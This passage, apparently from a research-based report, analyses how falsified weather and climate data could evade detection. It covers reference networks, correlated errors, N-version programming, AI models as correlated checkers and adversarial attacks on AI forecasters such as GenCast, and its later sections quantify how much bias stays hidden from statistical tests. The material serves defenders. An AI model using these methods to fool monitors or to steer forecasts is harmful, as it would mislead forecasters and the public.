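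One remedy, which WMO recommends, is to run old and new instruments side by side. Venema and colleagues mention Austrian work from 1854 that used parallel measurements to correct for changes in observing times. If the old and new thermometers each have independent noise of 0.5 °C, a year of daily comparisons reduces the uncertainty in their average difference to about 0.04 °C, so a shift of 0.3 °C would be obvious. But the comparison can expose a forger only if the forger does not also control the old thermometer. Most operators also stop the comparison once they have measured the effect of the new instrument, so it would not reveal a later falsification.

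Another check is to compare the network with a different observing system. *An Intercomparison of Temperature Trends in the U.S. Historical Climatology Network* (Vose, Applequist and colleagues, 2012) compared the US stations with six reanalyses, which apply a modern forecasting system to decades of past observations. From 1979 to 2008, the homogenized station data warmed by 0.327 °C per decade, and the average of the reanalyses warmed by 0.342 °C. If someone had lowered every station's readings by 0.3 °C from the midpoint of that period onward, the station trend would have fallen by about 0.15 °C per decade, ten times the gap between the two trends. But the reanalyses differ from one another, so a much smaller shift could go unnoticed.

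### The US Climate Reference Network

A third remedy is a reference network, a small set of well-documented, carefully calibrated instruments against which larger networks can be compared. NOAA began building one in 2001, partly in response to criticism of its older stations. *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization* (Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues, 2016) reports that corrections to the older network roughly double the warming it shows over the past century, which has made the corrections a target of political controversy.

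The US Climate Reference Network has 114 stations in the contiguous United States, all in rural places away from direct urban influence. Each station has three thermometers, with fans that draw outside air past them. The thermometers take a measurement every two seconds, and the station sends its data by satellite. NOAA's page *U.S. Climate Reference Network (USCRN)* adds that technicians calibrate the stations every year. If one thermometer fails or someone tampers with it, the network can rely on the two that still agree.

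Hausfather and colleagues compared this network with the older one from 2004 to 2015. To keep the comparison fair, they homogenized the older network's data again without using the reference stations. The two networks' national average temperatures were almost indistinguishable, but so were the older network's averages with and without corrections. The comparison therefore supports the older network's accuracy over those years but provides little evidence about the corrections.

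Comparing individual stations was a better test. The team matched older stations with reference stations up to 161 km away, which gave 651 pairs. Homogenization brought the older stations' trends closer to those of the reference stations, and the remaining differences were about as large as those between reference stations. This is good evidence that the corrections work for recent errors at single stations. The reference network did not exist before 2001, so it can't directly test the much larger corrections to earlier decades.

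The comparison also revealed an error that homogenization had missed. Daily maximum temperatures rose more slowly in the older network than in the reference network, both before and after correction. Because the gap appeared across much of the country and grew fairly steadily, Hausfather and colleagues suspected the older network's instruments, most of which have no fan, but they had not established the cause. Comparing the older stations with each other did not remove the error because it affected enough of them in the same way.

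A reference network could expose a coordinated falsification for the same reason. Suppose someone raises the readings of all 30 thermometers by 0.3 °C, and the region also has one untampered reference station with the same daily noise. Comparing the station's readings with the average of the 30 would reveal the shift about 59% of the time after one month, using a limit of three standard deviations. After a year, the difference would be about 11 times its uncertainty, so detection would be almost certain. The calculation assumes that the station's usual difference from the others is known from earlier, untampered data.

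The comparison works only if the forger can't alter the reference station too. Its three thermometers protect against a fault in one thermometer, but not against a fault in the equipment they share. Campbell Scientific's *U.S. Climate Reference Network* (2020), a case study by the equipment's manufacturer, reports that every station uses the same model of data logger. Someone who could alter that logger's software could change all three temperatures, at one station or at all 114.

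## How independent are instruments that look separate?

The rules for outvoting false instruments take f, the number of false ones, as given and leave out how hard it is for a forger to reach that number. With 30 stations, the median holds against 14 false ones. But if 16 of those stations run the same supplier's software, a forger who gets into that supplier gains a majority with a single break-in.

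Instruments can depend on each other in two ways. Their ordinary errors may be correlated, which analysts can sometimes measure. One party may also be able to change many of them at once, and this ability leaves no trace in the data until someone uses it.

### What correlated errors do to an average

So far, the 30 thermometers have had independent noise. If they all use the same model of shelter, which overheats a little on calm, sunny days, part of each day's error is common to every station. In this simple case, the correlation r is the share of the noise variance that is common to the stations. It is 0 if they share no noise and 1 if their errors are identical.

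Averaging shrinks the part of the noise that differs between stations and leaves the common part alone. If each of n stations has noise with standard deviation σ, the variance of their mean is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The mean of m independent readings has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of instruments:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

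| Correlation r | Effective number for 30 stations | Standard deviation of the mean | Most that any number of stations could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.09 °C | No limit |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 0.18 °C | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.28 °C | 3.3 |

The last column is 1/r, which the effective number approaches as the network grows. At r = 0.3, adding 270 stations of the same kind would raise the effective number by about 0.2. Adding one station whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it by 1, provided the analyst gave that station enough weight.

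Correlated errors are hard to detect by comparing stations with each other, because subtracting the mean of the other 29 stations from one station's reading cancels the error they share. At a correlation of r = 0.3, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.43 °C, compared with 0.51 °C when the noise is independent. The stations therefore agree more closely even though their average is three times less precise. Measuring r requires an outside reference, such as a thermometer in a different kind of shelter.

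The effective number describes the precision of a plain average when all the instruments are about equally noisy. It does not cover a constant bias, because r describes errors that vary from day to day. It also doesn't measure how many stations a forger would have to corrupt. If 30 stations have an effective number of 3.1 but separate owners, a forger would still have to corrupt 15 of them to control the median. But if all 30 take software from one company, that company could change every reading, even if the stations' noise is independent.

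### Counting controllers

When the threat is malice, the office should count the parties a forger would have to compromise. Suppose one company supplies the firmware (an instrument's built-in software) for 16 of the 30 stations, and seven smaller companies supply two stations each. The office could give each station equal weight by taking the median of all 30 readings. Or it could give each supplier equal weight by averaging the readings from each supplier's stations and taking the median of the eight averages.

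| What the forger compromises | False stations | One vote per station | One vote per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large supplier | 16 of 30 | The forger controls the result | The result stays within the honest range |
| Four small suppliers | 8 of 30 | The result stays within the honest range | The forger controls the result |

Voting by supplier raises the number of break-ins needed from one to four. It reduces precision only slightly. When everyone is honest, the mean of the eight supplier averages has a standard deviation of about 0.12 °C, compared with 0.09 °C for the mean of all 30 stations. The office can calculate both medians every day, since a large gap between them would be a reason to check the biggest supplier.

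Voting by supplier is weak because it gives small companies as much say as large ones. A forger might find four small firms easier to break into than one large firm, or might set up new firms to gain votes. Two brands may also sell the same hardware under different labels, so the office would count one controller twice.

Firmware is only one of the layers that stations can share. The same 30 stations might have eight firmware suppliers, three operators, two calibration laboratories and one data centre. A forger can attack any of these layers, so the one with the fewest controllers limits how independent the stations are. Here that is the data centre, and no method of counting votes among firmware suppliers would protect against someone who controls it.

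### Two frozen sensors on an Airbus

Redundant instruments can fail together from a common cause even when nobody falsifies their data. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the sea off southern France, killing all seven people on board. It had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the plane. Flight computers use them to stop pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift and the plane stalls.

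Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors, and water got into at least two of them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the water froze at cruising altitude and fixed the first two vanes at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees. A case study by Albright, which reproduces the official findings, gives 3.8 degrees for the second vane. Both angles were normal for cruising, so neither reading looked wrong. The plane's monitoring system gave no warning because the two vanes had stuck at nearly the same time and angle. The French investigators at BEA confirm in *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* that both vanes stayed stuck until the end of the flight.

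About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed the plane at around 3,000 feet to check that the stall protection worked. The protection never acted because two sensors still showed a cruising angle. The third sensor was working and set off the stall warning, but the crew lost control, and the recordings stopped 62 seconds later.

The pilots also contributed to the accident. They had no training for such a test and improvised it far below the 14,000 feet in Airbus's manual. They also left the tail trim fully nose-up after the computers stopped adjusting it. Still, the accident shows how a count of instruments can mislead. By the 2f + 1 rule, three sensors can tolerate one false one, but a single careless rinse caused two sensors to give false readings that agreed.

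A different comparison did detect the problem. The plane's computers estimated its weight in two ways, once from the angle of attack and once from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. The two estimates disagreed, and the computers displayed a message to check the weight, but nobody noticed the message. Ice in the vanes could not affect the fuel figures, so the estimate based on fuel was independent of the icing, unlike the reading from the second vane.

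The A320's angle of attack sensors once shared a point of control. Bureau Veritas' *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991), a safety order for early A320s, dealt with a test command that could move two of the sensors to a high angle together, after which the computers might have pushed the nose down. The order told airlines to disconnect two wires to disable the command. This was simpler than adding a fourth sensor, which might have been wired to the same command.

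### What observing networks share

Weather forecasting appears to have enormous redundancy. ECMWF's *Observations* says that the centre receives 800 million observations a day, of which 60 million are available for its forecasts after quality control. Most come from satellites, and the centre processes data from about 90 satellite instruments. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) says that satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that forecasters merge into their models.

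Counting controllers instead of satellites gives much smaller numbers. Imgrund and colleagues list 49 weather satellites run by American agencies, 14 by European ones and 3 by Chinese ones. If each satellite had one vote, the United States would hold 74% of the votes. Its satellites belong to NOAA, NASA and the Navy, so a lone intruder would probably need more than one break-in to reach them all, but the US government could order all three agencies to falsify their data. If each government had one vote instead, there would be three votes, the minimum needed to outvote one government that falsified its data.

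Instruments on the ground share less visible things:

- **Time signals.** Many seismometers set their clocks by navigation satellites. Analysts locate an earthquake from differences in arrival time, and the fastest waves travel roughly 6 km a second through the Earth's crust. A false time signal that put some stations' clocks out by one second could move the estimated location by several kilometres, although every seismometer recorded the ground correctly. Signed time signals would make this harder.
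- **Instrument makers.** The US Climate Reference Network, for example, depends on a single model of data logger.
- **Calibration laboratories.** Thermometers from rival makers may trace their calibration to the same national standard, so comparing the makers would not reveal an error there.
- **Processing code.** An error in NOAA's homogenization software can affect stations that have nothing else in common.

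Data hubs are another shared dependency. The US National Weather Service sends data to many users through a satellite broadcast called NOAAPort. The agency's *Public Information Statement 26-63* (2026) announces a plan to retire NOAAPort as early as 31 August 2027 and move to cloud-based services, which the agency expects to improve efficiency and reliability. Retiring the broadcast will also remove a second route for the data. A user who receives the same reading by satellite and over the internet can compare the two copies to detect tampering along one route, though not a change made before the agency sent them.

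Weather balloons are one of the main checks on satellites. A balloon carries a thermometer through the air, while a satellite infers temperature from radiation that reaches it in space, so the two are unlikely to share an error. But the United States has recently launched fewer balloons. Pillion (2025), in *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*, reported the start of the cuts in March 2025. The president-elect of the American Meteorological Society compared the cuts to removing bolts from a steel building without knowing how many it can lose before it becomes unsafe.

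The gaps lasted for more than a year. CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* reported in 2026 that the agency was hiring hundreds of entry-level employees after losing about 15% of its staff the year before. Gerard (2026) reports in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* that in late October 2026, large parts of the central and western United States were still missing the morning launch that WMO standards require. Broken facilities and the staff shortage had both contributed. Morning launches returned to normal in early November, and CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* says that offices nationwide were told to resume their pre-2025 schedule.

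Losing 12 hours of balloon data may barely affect a forecast that uses 60 million observations a day. The loss matters more for checking those observations, because balloon data can settle a disagreement between satellite and aircraft measurements of the air at the same height.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The obvious remedy for shared processing code is to have several teams each write their own version and compare the results. Engineers call this N-version programming, and the gain in reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

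In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

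Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 tests with multiple failures.

The students worked separately but still made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved at least two programs, and programs from different universities shared failures. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be harder, so that different people got them wrong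 in the same way. They did not blame the written specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

The researchers cautioned that their result came from one fairly small program. They said it showed that the gain from writing several versions could be smaller than engineers had calculated, not that writing them was useless.

Independent failure is also very difficult to prove for good programs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing cannot establish it for the most reliable software. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, they will fail together on one input in a trillion. If they actually fail together on one in a billion, the pair is a thousand times less reliable than expected, but a tester who tried one input every second would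 wait about 32 years, on average, to see the first joint failure.

AI has made extra versions of a program easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment by giving its specification to AI systems from several companies. The researchers ran a million tests on the resulting 48 working programs, which were written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

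Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. A majority vote removes errors that only one program makes, but not errors that two of the three share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve AI models. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote every version, the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. A weather service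 that wants a second version of its quality-control code should therefore at least get it from a different model.

### Several AI models as separate witnesses

An agency might also have several AI models examine a suspicious record and trust their verdict if they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

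| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. After adjusting for accuracy, sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Buying models from different companies therefore spreads control across more suppliers, which helps if one is corrupt, but it does much less to keep the models from making the same unintentional errors.

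Customers also cannot see some of the links between models. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More recently, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar lack of independence among nine models from seven developers. It gave them 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, the effective-number formula counts the nine models as about 2.2 independent ones, and any number of similar models as at most 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. Independent models with the same individual error rates would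 have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not reliably identify which models were right.

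None of these tests used weather data, and the correlation between models may be higher or lower when they judge sensor records. Suppose it is about the same, at 0.39, and each of two models misses 10% of forged records. About 4.5% of forged records would then get past both models, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

A forger with access to the first model could make this worse by testing many false records on it and submitting only those it accepts. The second model would then let through 10% of them if the two models' misses were independent, but about 45% if the misses had a correlation of 0.39. A technician who visits the station with a calibrated thermometer would be a better second check than another model, because a false record that the first model accepts has no effect on the thermometer's reading.

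## How much can a forger who knows the checks change unnoticed?

A technician with a calibrated thermometer will catch a large falsification, but a forger who expects the visit can keep the change small enough to look like noise. The largest change that can go unnoticed depends on how noisy the instruments are, how long the comparison lasts and how many false alarms the checkers will accept.

A test can raise a false alarm over honest readings or miss false ones. It can avoid all misses by always sounding the alarm, or all false alarms by never sounding it, but either way it is useless, and its false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to one. The rates also add up to one if the alarm sounds at random, so a test is informative only if they add up to less than one.

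Suppose one of the 30 thermometers reads 0.1 °C too high every day, and an analyst can compare it with an honest, noise-free reference. After one day, the lowest total error rate any test could achieve is 0.92, barely better than guessing. It falls to 0.58 after 30 days and 0.06 after a year.

### How long a small bias stays hidden

An analyst chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, then works out how much data the test needs. Each day's difference between the thermometer and the reference is the day's noise plus the bias, d. The average difference over n days has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n.

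For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the analyst sets the limit 3.09 standard deviations above zero, because an honest average exceeds that only once in 1,000 tests. For a 90% chance of catching the forger, the bias must lie another 1.28 standard deviations above the limit. So the smallest bias that the test will reliably catch is

d = (3.09 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives the number of days needed:

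n = ((3.09 + 1.28) × 0.5/d)²

| Constant bias | Days needed |
|---|---|
| 1 °C | 5 |
| 0.5 °C | 20 |
| 0.1 °C | About 477 |
| 0.05 °C | About 1,910 (5 years) |
| 0.01 °C | About 47,700 (131 years) |

Halving the bias quadruples the time needed to detect it, so the bias that a forger can hide shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of data. A cautious forger would want much less than a 90% chance of being caught, so the next table also gives the bias that the same test would catch only 10% of the time.

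| Length of record | Bias caught 90% of the time | Bias caught 10% of the time | Total added at the smaller bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.40 °C | 0.17 °C | 5 degree-days |
| 1 year | 0.11 °C | 0.05 °C | 17 degree-days |
| 10 years | 0.04 °C | 0.015 °C | 55 degree-days |

The last column is the daily bias multiplied by the number of days. This total keeps growing even though the daily bias shrinks, which matters if a contract pays according to the sum of a season's temperatures.

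These figures are optimistic for the analyst. If the reference has the same daily noise as the thermometer, every waiting time doubles. Noise that persists from day to day also slows detection. With a correlation of 0.5 between one day's noise and the next day's, a bias of 0.1 °C would take nearly four years to catch instead of 16 months. The 0.1% false-alarm rate applies only to a single test at the end of the period. An analyst who repeated the test every morning would have many more chances of a false alarm and need a stricter limit.

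Falsifying more stations can make a forger easier to catch. If all 30 thermometers read 0.1 °C too high, an analyst who compares their average with the noise-free reference needs only 16 days to detect it, while one who tests each station separately still needs 477. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) distinguishes between these two kinds of checking, since a forger who expects separate tests has weaker checks to evade. But pooling the stations helps little if the reference is noisy. With daily noise of 0.5 °C in the reference, the analyst would need about 493 days even with all 30 stations, so a better reference would help far more than extra thermometers.

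### The square-root law

Radio engineers have studied the similar problem of hiding a message in noise. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012), Alice wants to send a message to Bob while Willie, a warden, listens for any sign of a transmission. Willie knows how Alice's system works, except for a secret code that she shares with Bob.

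They proved that if Alice can use the channel n times, the longest message she can safely hide grows as the square root of n, so 100 times as many uses let her hide a message only ten times as long. If she tries to send more, then as n grows, either Willie detects her or Bob can't read the message reliably.

*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains why. The total noise power that Willie receives grows in proportion to n, but its random variation grows only as the square root of n, and Alice's signal must fit within that variation. The forger's total in the last column of the table also grows as the square root of n.

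Alice's signal is harder to detect than a constant bias. A constant bias shifts the average of the readings, but her signal swings both ways and leaves the average unchanged, so Willie has to look for extra variation. A forger could also add random shifts to a thermometer's readings, some up and some down. With the same error rates as before, an analyst with a year of data would catch such shifts only if their standard deviation was about 0.3 °C or more. Ten years of data would lower that threshold to about 0.16 °C. Random shifts would barely affect a climate average, but a forecast can be sensitive to the pattern of errors as well as to their average.

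Willie's task is also harder if he doesn't know when Alice will transmit. In the thermometer example, this helps the forger only modestly. An analyst who knew which week to examine could reliably catch a bias of 0.83 °C. If the false week could be any of the 52 in a year, the analyst would need a stricter limit to avoid extra false alarms, and could reliably catch only biases of about 1.02 °C or more.

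### Stealth against every possible test

A forger who knows the checks could tailor the false readings to one test, and the analyst could respond with another. This could go on indefinitely, so control engineers ask what a forger could hide from every possible test.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, call an attack strictly stealthy if no test can flag it more often than it flags honest data. They also define weaker grades of stealth, which limit how quickly evidence against the forger may build up. They measure the evidence by relative entropy, which describes how different the false data are from honest data on average. For a constant bias in one thermometer, the evidence per day is

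d²/(2 × 0.5²) = 2d²

Halving the bias from 0.1 °C to 0.05 °C cuts the evidence from 0.02 to 0.005 units a day, so detection takes four times as long.

For each grade of stealth, Bai and colleagues calculated a limit on how much error an attacker could cause in a system's estimate of its own state. The limit depends on the system, its noise and what the attacker knows, but not on the defender's test. In the thermometer example, a forger who reveals no more than 0.02 units of evidence a day can add at most 0.1 °C to every reading. Bai and colleagues studied attackers who replace a machine's commands, not its sensor readings, and assumed a linear system whose noise follows a known bell curve, so the exact limits would be different for a weather network.

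Their definition lets evidence accumulate slowly forever, so a patient defender could eventually catch the attacker. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) uses a stricter definition that limits the total evidence for all time. No constant bias can meet it, however small. If the forger wants to keep the sum of the defender's two error rates above 0.9 forever, a single shift of 0.07 °C on one day uses up all the change that the paper's formula guarantees to be safe. Yet attacks on a large class of nonlinear systems can meet even this standard. A forger can therefore hide false data in something other than noise, as the power-grid attacks did by imitating a change that the grid could really have undergone.

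### When more data does not help

All the waiting times above depend on having a reference that the forger has not altered. Without one, an equal shift at all 30 stations does not change their residuals, so the residuals provide no evidence of the forgery even after a century.

An imperfect reference creates a similar limit. If its calibration could be wrong by 0.05 °C, the analyst can't attribute a steady difference of 0.05 °C to the thermometer, no matter how long the comparison lasts. A forger who was present from the first day could also have built the bias into the station's usual offset.

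Tests for extra variation need an accurate value for the honest noise. Bash and colleagues' warden can limit Alice to the square-root law only if he knows the noise level on his own channel. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that when he is unsure of it, she can keep sending at a steady rate without detection. Suppose an analyst knows only that a thermometer's honest noise has a standard deviation between 0.45 and 0.55 °C. If it is really 0.45 °C, a forger could indefinitely add random shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.32 °C, because the total would still be within the range the analyst considers normal.

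### Small errors in an AI weather forecast

Forecasting models can turn a small falsification into a large error. Imgrund and colleagues tested this with GenCast, a Google AI model that predicts the weather from its two most recent states, 12 hours apart. Each state contains more than five million values on a global grid of 65,160 points.

The team chose 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas and a random date in 2022 for each. They altered the grid from two days before each date to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain at the site. They counted a forecast as extreme if it differed from the seasonal normal by more than a fixed amount, based on the top 1% of yearly maximum deviations.

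| | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the forecast at the largest disturbance | 30.7 m/s | 24.6 °C | 221 mm |
| Average increase in noise needed for an extreme forecast | About 0.08% | About 0.08% | Under 0.05% |
| Attacks detected at the level needed for an extreme forecast | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

Imgrund and colleagues limited the noise that the attack added across the whole grid, so a large share of the values could change slightly, even though they describe the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. Independent noise adds up in squares, so if the percentages refer to the total noise, an increase of 0.08% means that the added errors were small but still about 4% as large as the existing ones.

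The team also hid real events in forecasts. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, they removed the rain from the forecast for their target region. The false forecast showed the storm weakening at sea, which was plausible. They also moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans. When they hid a 2006 European heat wave, however, GenCast predicted 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably have questioned during a summer heat wave.

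To see whether the attacks were detectable, the team tested the grid for extra variation. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming the honest noise was constant and perfectly known, but the test still caught very few of the attacks. By contrast, it caught more than 95% of attacks that used two older methods, except for one method's attacks on temperature, where it caught 46%.

Imgrund and colleagues don't give the test's false-alarm rate, which makes their detection figures harder to interpret. It was probably no higher than 0.2%, since a test for extra variation should flag altered data at least as often as honest data, and this one flagged only 0.2% of the rain attacks. A forecasting centre might accept a higher rate. If the rate was 0.1% and all the wind and temperature attacks were equally hard to detect, raising it to 5% would have increased detection of those attacks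 from 3% to about a third. With two checks a day, a 5% rate would mean about 36 false alarms a year.

The largest forecast errors and the lowest detection rates also come from different attacks. The team calculated detection rates for the smallest disturbance that produced an extreme forecast, not for the larger one that added 24.6 °C. Under the same rough assumptions, the test would have caught about three-quarters of the largest wind and temperature disturbances. These calculations still assume the defender knows the noise perfectly, and the test would do worse without that knowledge.

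### How realistic was the attack?

The study gave the attacker full access to the forecasting model, one of several advantages that a real attacker might lack. Imgrund and colleagues say that many leading weather models are public, but they admit that keeping a model secret would make the attack much harder. An attacker who had to learn by trial and error might need at least 1,000 attempts, which would take 500 days with a model that runs every 12 hours. The attacker could instead build an imitation of the model from its published forecasts, but that would also be slow.

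A more serious limitation is that the team altered the finished grid, after data assimilation had merged the observations. They argue that one of the roughly 100 contributing satellites could cause a disturbance of this size, since satellites in polar orbit pass over every part of the Earth about twice a day. But the attack also depends on the pattern of the errors, and false satellite readings would have to produce that pattern after the assimilation software had combined them with other observations and a recent forecast.

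If assimilation scrambled a forger's pattern, the remaining errors might act more like random noise and change the forecast less. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the developers of another AI model, FourCastNet, added random noise to its starting conditions, the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the original. Carefully chosen changes had a much larger effect. The GenCast study doesn't show how much of the pattern would survive assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues point out that newer systems aim to forecast directly from raw observations, which would remove this obstacle for the forger.

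The study also altered only one pair of starting states, although forecasters update their predictions as new observations arrive. A real forger would have to keep up the deception until someone acted on the forecast. Imgrund and colleagues think this could help the forger, because assimilation carries old errors forward and smaller changes could be spread over a longer period. A longer attack would also give the defender more data. On the rough assumptions above, ten successive disturbances over five days would raise detection of the wind and temperature attacks from 3% to about 77%, but detection of the rain attacks would remain below 1%.

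A centre could also compare the AI forecast with one from a conventional physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues consider this inadequate. If the centre ran the second model only when the AI predicted something extreme, it would never check a forecast from which a forger had removed a storm. Running both models every time would solve this problem. They also argue that a disagreement wouldn't prove an attack, since AI models sometimes predict extreme weather earlier than conventional ones. But a forecaster doesn't need proof of forgery to treat a disputed forecast with caution.

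### Repeating the attack on other forecasts

Later work supports the finding that small changes can distort these models' forecasts, but also shows that the changes may leave traces. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) ran a restricted version of the GenCast attack on all 219 events from 2022 that met their definition of extreme rainfall. They tried to reduce the predicted rain by changing only temperature and wind, in only one of the two starting states.

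The attack nearly eliminated rain in the target areas. In some cases, including in India and Mozambique, the rain vanished without any increase nearby, which Ueyama and colleagues considered physically unrealistic. The changes to the starting state also had implausible patterns across the atmosphere's layers and variables. A check for such patterns might catch attacks that a test of total variation would miss. Imgrund and colleagues had made a similar suggestion, because their attack did not have to obey strict physical relationships.

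This is a promising lead, but it isn't a working defence. Ueyama and colleagues were studying how people might one day reduce real rainfall, not how to detect attacks. Their method produced more plausible changes and still reduced the predicted rain, though by less. A forger who knew about a plausibility check might therefore be able to pass it by accepting a smaller effect.

Studies of GraphCast, another Google model, have had mixed results. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) could control the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones, but temperature and wind in the altered forecasts varied unrealistically from place to place. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025), most of the false wind and pressure values stayed within the normal range, so a simple range check would have accepted them. According to the same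 study, some false cyclone tracks may be impossible to produce with any feasible change to GraphCast's starting conditions.

Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, also steered AI forecasts towards chosen outcomes while keeping the altered data close to the original, so GenCast is not the only model with this weakness. It is unclear whether someone who controlled only real instruments could exploit it.

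### Large biases and well-placed small ones

Whether a hidden falsification matters depends on how people use the data. Some harms grow in proportion to the bias, so limiting the bias also limits the harm. But a small bias can still do a lot of harm when the outcome depends on a threshold or on a model that amplifies small differences.

| Forger's aim | Change needed | How easily an honest reference exposes it |
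|---|---|---|
| Make a season look 1 °C warmer | 1 °C every day | In about 5 days |
| Add 0.1 °C per decade to a warming trend | A drift of 0.01 °C a year | In about 12 years |
| Push one day over a payout limit | 0.2 °C on one day | About 0.4% of the time |

The harms in the first two rows need a large or lasting bias. A climate record is fairly well protected if an honest reference exists, because the forger has to keep adding to the evidence. Twelve years is a long time, but climate researchers work with longer records.

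In the last row, an insurer pays €10,000 if the temperature reaches 35 °C, and the true maximum is 34.8 °C. The forger needs to add only 0.2 °C, which is less than half of the thermometer's daily noise. Doing this on four days a year would raise the annual average by about 0.002 °C, and an analyst who tested only the average would need about 2,700 years of data to notice. Comparing the number of days just above and just below 35 °C, as researchers did with Chinese pollution reports, would be a much better test, but it would still take a long time to detect four false days a year.

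A forger who controls the whole reading can change even more unnoticed, because the square-root law applies to people who add a signal to noise they don't control. Bash and colleagues note that the law can fail when someone hides a message in a file, because the sender replaces part of the file and can match its usual statistics. A forger who replaces a thermometer's readings can likewise choose the noise.

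For example, suppose bets depend on the temperature on 30 known days in a year. The forger could generate a year of realistic noise and assign the 30 warmest errors to those days. Readings on those days would then be about 0.92 °C too high on average. The forger would have changed only the order of the errors, so comparing the whole year with a perfect reference would still show the usual average and spread. An analyst who knew about the bets could test those 30 days separately and would find a bias ten times its uncertainty.

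Knowing what a forger stands to gain can therefore be more useful than years of extra data. It can also help people write contracts that give people less reason to cheat. If the insurer paid €2,000 for each degree above 30 °C, a day at 35 °C would still cost the insurer €10,000, but adding 0.2 °C would gain the forger only €400. A forecasting centre can't remove the incentive so easily, because the model itself turns a small error into a large one.

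## What does AI change for forgers and for checkers?

To falsify a network's data unnoticed, a forger needs believable readings, control of enough instruments and knowledge of the checks. AI makes all three easier to get, but it also makes some kinds of checking easier. Much of the evidence comes from clinical trials, opinion polls and satellite images, so it applies only partly to thermometers.

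### Invented patients

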